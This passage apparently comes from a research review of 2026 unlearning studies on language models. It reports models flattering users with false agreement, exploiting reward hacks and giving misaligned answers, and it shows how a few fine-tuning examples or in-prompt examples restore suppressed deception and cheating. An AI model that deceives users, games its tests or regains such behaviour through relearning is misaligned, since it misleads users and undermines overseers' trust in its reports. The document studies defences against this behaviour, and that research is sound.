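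### After further training

The next table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after He and colleagues trained the treated models on insecure code again. The 18,000 examples are three passes through the data that first caused the behaviour.

| Earlier treatment | Before further training | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original model | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
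| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Ascent on insecure code | 4.3 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Ascent on misaligned answers | 32.1 | 12.7 | 23.1 |
| GRPO after fine-tuning | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| PEARL after fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The effect of ascent on the insecure code lasted about as long as that of fine-tuning on safe answers, even though ascent acts directly on the data that caused the problem. The difference between them after 18,000 examples is well within the variation between runs. Both treatments gave some protection, since the original model ended at 26.5 per cent after the same training. PEARL's effect lasted far longer. PEARL samples up to three times as many answers as GRPO, but when He and colleagues gave GRPO the same number of samples, its rate still reached 1.5 per cent after 18,000 examples, compared with 0.12 per cent for PEARL.

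Cheating returned faster. On GPT-OSS-20B, training on 2,000 cheating examples (about 16 updates at a batch size of 128) raised the exploit rate from 5.9 to 35.5 per cent in the fine-tuned model, from 6.6 to 36.3 per cent in the GRPO model, and from 2.0 to 21.8 per cent in the PEARL model. On Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning held up better than PEARL at this point, perhaps because the fine-tuning data directly targeted the hints. He et al. give no comparable figures for ascent, because it had damaged the model's responses. They report that the further training restored that model's normal abilities and that its exploit rate kept rising with more examples.

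Harmless training can weaken suppression too. He and colleagues trained the cheating models on 6,000 maths and coding problems without hints. On GPT-OSS-20B, the exploit rate roughly doubled, to 11.1 per cent after fine-tuning, 12.4 per cent after GRPO and 4.1 per cent after PEARL. All three rates were still well below the original model's.

On Qwen3-4B, all three methods ended with exploit rates between 4.0 and 5.2 per cent after training on harmless problems, but this is little evidence of durability. The model that had collapsed under GRPO began this training at 74.8 per cent and finished at 5.2 per cent. If training on harmless problems can remove most of the cheating by itself, a low rate afterwards does not show that the earlier treatment lasted. The broadly harmful model also stayed safe after this training, whichever of the three treatments it had received.

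Developers could also apply unlearning before a risky round of training instead of after it. Fine-tuning a model to show one behaviour sometimes produces another, unintended one. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) applies NPO to the unintended behaviour before fine-tuning to prevent it. The developer has to know in advance which behaviours occur together, so the paper presents the method as a proof of principle.

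### Adding an unlearning term to honest answers

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) comes closer to testing whether an unlearning term makes training on preferred responses last longer. Tang and Khanna studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1, which often answer correctly when asked neutrally but agree with a user's mistake when the system prompt tells them to please the user. For each question where this happened, they recorded both the deceptive answer and the honest answer.

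They then compared several ways of using these pairs. NPO lowered the probability of the deceptive answers, with a retain term on the honest answers to neutral questions. Another method, descent steering, used gradient descent to train the model to give its own honest answer under pressure. The table also includes a test of whether a model still keeps harmless secrets, such as a surprise party, when instructed to.

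| Training | Deceptive answers, DeepSeek | Deceptive answers, QwQ | Secrets kept out of 30, DeepSeek | Secrets kept out of 30, QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 66.6% | 28 | 27 |
| NPO | 25.0% | 2.5% | 25 | 18 |
| Honest answers | 2.5% | 0.7% | 2 | 2 |
| PACT | 2.5% | 1.0% | 25 | 28 |

NPO removed only half of the deception on the DeepSeek model. On QwQ it removed nearly all of the false claims, but the model often kept its flattering tone, telling users that their intuition was very close to the truth. Training on honest answers worked on both models, but it also taught the model to ignore system prompts in general, because the model had written those answers without seeing the system prompt. Scores on ordinary benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, but the share of harmless system-prompt instructions that QwQ followed fell from 94 to 75 per cent.

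Tang and Khanna's proposed method, PACT, changes the preferred responses so that each honest answer begins with a short acknowledgement of the pressure and a decision not to give in to it. It also adds a retain set containing harmless uses of the system prompt. Neither change was enough on its own.

Deliberate training on deceptive answers quickly brought the deception back. In the models trained on honest answers, ten updates, each on a single deceptive answer, raised the deception rate on new questions from 1 to 65 per cent for QwQ and from 5 to 83 per cent for the DeepSeek model. PACT was almost as easy to undo, with rates of 59 and 79 per cent after the same updates. These rates come from an automatic text matcher, but an audit found that most of the flagged answers were deceptive. The removal did withstand harmless training, as a hundred updates on honest answers to related questions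 had almost no effect.

Adding an NPO-type term on the deceptive answers made the honest-answer training much harder to undo with a ten-example attack. This is some of the most direct evidence that an unlearning term can add robustness that training on preferred responses lacks. The term did not make the models more honest before the attack, when deception rates were slightly higher with it than without it. It also further reduced useful behaviour. The share of user instructions followed exactly fell from 77 to 70 per cent for QwQ and from 62 to 50 per cent for the DeepSeek model.

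Another addition, which simulates the attack during training, gave similar protection. After ten examples, the deception rate was 4 per cent on QwQ and 11 per cent on the DeepSeek model. But the protection failed on QwQ after 25 examples, and an attack at three times the learning rate assumed in the simulation brought back most of the deception on both models. Combining either addition with PACT might have avoided some of the damage, but Tang and Khanna did not do this.

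### Filtering the ascent step

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, argue that unlearning is easy to reverse because it changes the wrong parts of the model. Two of them had also worked on MUDMAN, which skips weights where unlearning and retention conflict. RepSelect instead filters directions in the weight matrices, in four steps.

1. Train a temporary adapter on the forget set for one pass, so that the unwanted behaviour is active.
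2. Go through the forget set once, adding up the ascent gradients without changing the model.
3. Weaken the strongest directions in the summed gradient of each feedforward matrix.
4. Remove the adapter and take a single ascent step with the filtered gradient.

Singular value decomposition makes the third step possible. It splits the summed gradient *G* into directions, each with a strength λ<sub>i</sub>:

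$$G = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^\top$$

RepSelect takes the 512 strongest directions and replaces their strengths with

$$\lambda_i' = \frac{\lambda_{\min}^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where λ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest strength among the 512. All other directions stay as they are. If three of the strengths are 100, 10 and 1, and 1 is the smallest, they become 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The direction that dominated the gradient now contributes least.

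The strongest directions mostly represent things that the forget set shares with ordinary text. For hazardous biology, some corresponded to words such as "virus", and others to "the" and "in". Changing the weights along these directions harms general ability, and further training on similar text easily reverses the change. Sondej and colleagues looked at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured what share of each weight change, within the main directions they analysed, fell in the 50 strongest. The share was 34 per cent for an attacker who fine-tuned the model on the forgotten material, between 33 and 41 per cent for four existing unlearning methods, and only about 6 per cent for RepSelect.

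The version that Sondej and colleagues tested is pure ascent, with no retain term and no preferred responses. They compared it with five methods, including gradient difference and NPO, on three models and five forget sets. Three sets covered knowledge, and two covered tendencies, namely sycophancy (flattery and reflexive agreement with the user) and encouraging cruelty to animals. They stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted by a small fixed amount. They then trained each model for ten passes on further examples of the unwanted material and recorded the worst result.

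In all 15 combinations, RepSelect lowered the probability of unwanted answers after this relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the next best method. The sycophancy test is especially relevant to descent steering because gradient difference trained on preferred responses in it. The test used 250 prompts with a flattering response to each, and its retain set contained impartial responses to the same prompts. RepSelect did not use the impartial responses and still outperformed gradient difference. Sondej and colleagues also tried other limits on drift, but only for hazardous biology on Llama, where RepSelect performed best at every limit.

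The behaviour can return even when a method suppresses it much better than the others do. The table gives the average per-token probability of unwanted answers for the biology and animal-cruelty sets.

| Model and forget set | Original model | After RepSelect | After RepSelect and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.160 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, biology | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
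| Llama 3.1 8B, animal cruelty | 0.156 | 0.128 | 0.178 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, animal cruelty | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.183 |

Hazardous biology stayed mostly forgotten after relearning. For animal cruelty, however, relearning left both treated models more likely to give harmful answers than the original models had been before any relearning. RepSelect has an advantage on this set only when compared with models that went through the same relearning.

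Sondej and colleagues defend the result by noting that small differences per token compound. If each token is 13 per cent less probable, as on animal cruelty, a given 50-token answer is about a thousand times less likely than from an original model after the same relearning. But by the same arithmetic, that answer is about 700 times more likely from the treated Llama model after relearning than from the original model before relearning. Both calculations concern one exact wording, and the model could give a differently worded answer that is just as harmful.

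Tendencies may be harder to remove because the original models already suppress them most of the time, so gradient ascent has little to act on. The temporary adapter brings the behaviour out first. Without it, RepSelect lost between 14 and 66 per cent of its effect on the two tendencies and on facts about real people, but almost nothing on biology and cybersecurity. Longer unlearning runs suppressed more at first but left the model less resistant to relearning.

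Even with the filter, ascent has no natural stopping point. At the standard limit on drift, MMLU accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point in the models tested. When Sondej and colleagues allowed 30 times as much drift in a biology test, Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 71 to 49 per cent.

An attacker who cannot train a model may still recover a behaviour through prompts. Sondej and colleagues put five examples of cruel answers in the prompt and measured the probability of further cruel answers. On Llama, this probability was 0.200 for the original model, 0.145 after NPO, 0.020 after gradient difference and 0.013 after RepSelect. They tuned these models separately from those in the relearning test, so the figures do not show that a single model can resist both attacks.

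Facts can survive unlearning in the same way. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) reports that strategic prompts could often recover facts that standard tests had scored as forgotten. The underlying paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), found this even for a method that pairs unlearning with training on alternative answers, but it tested facts about invented authors, not behaviour.
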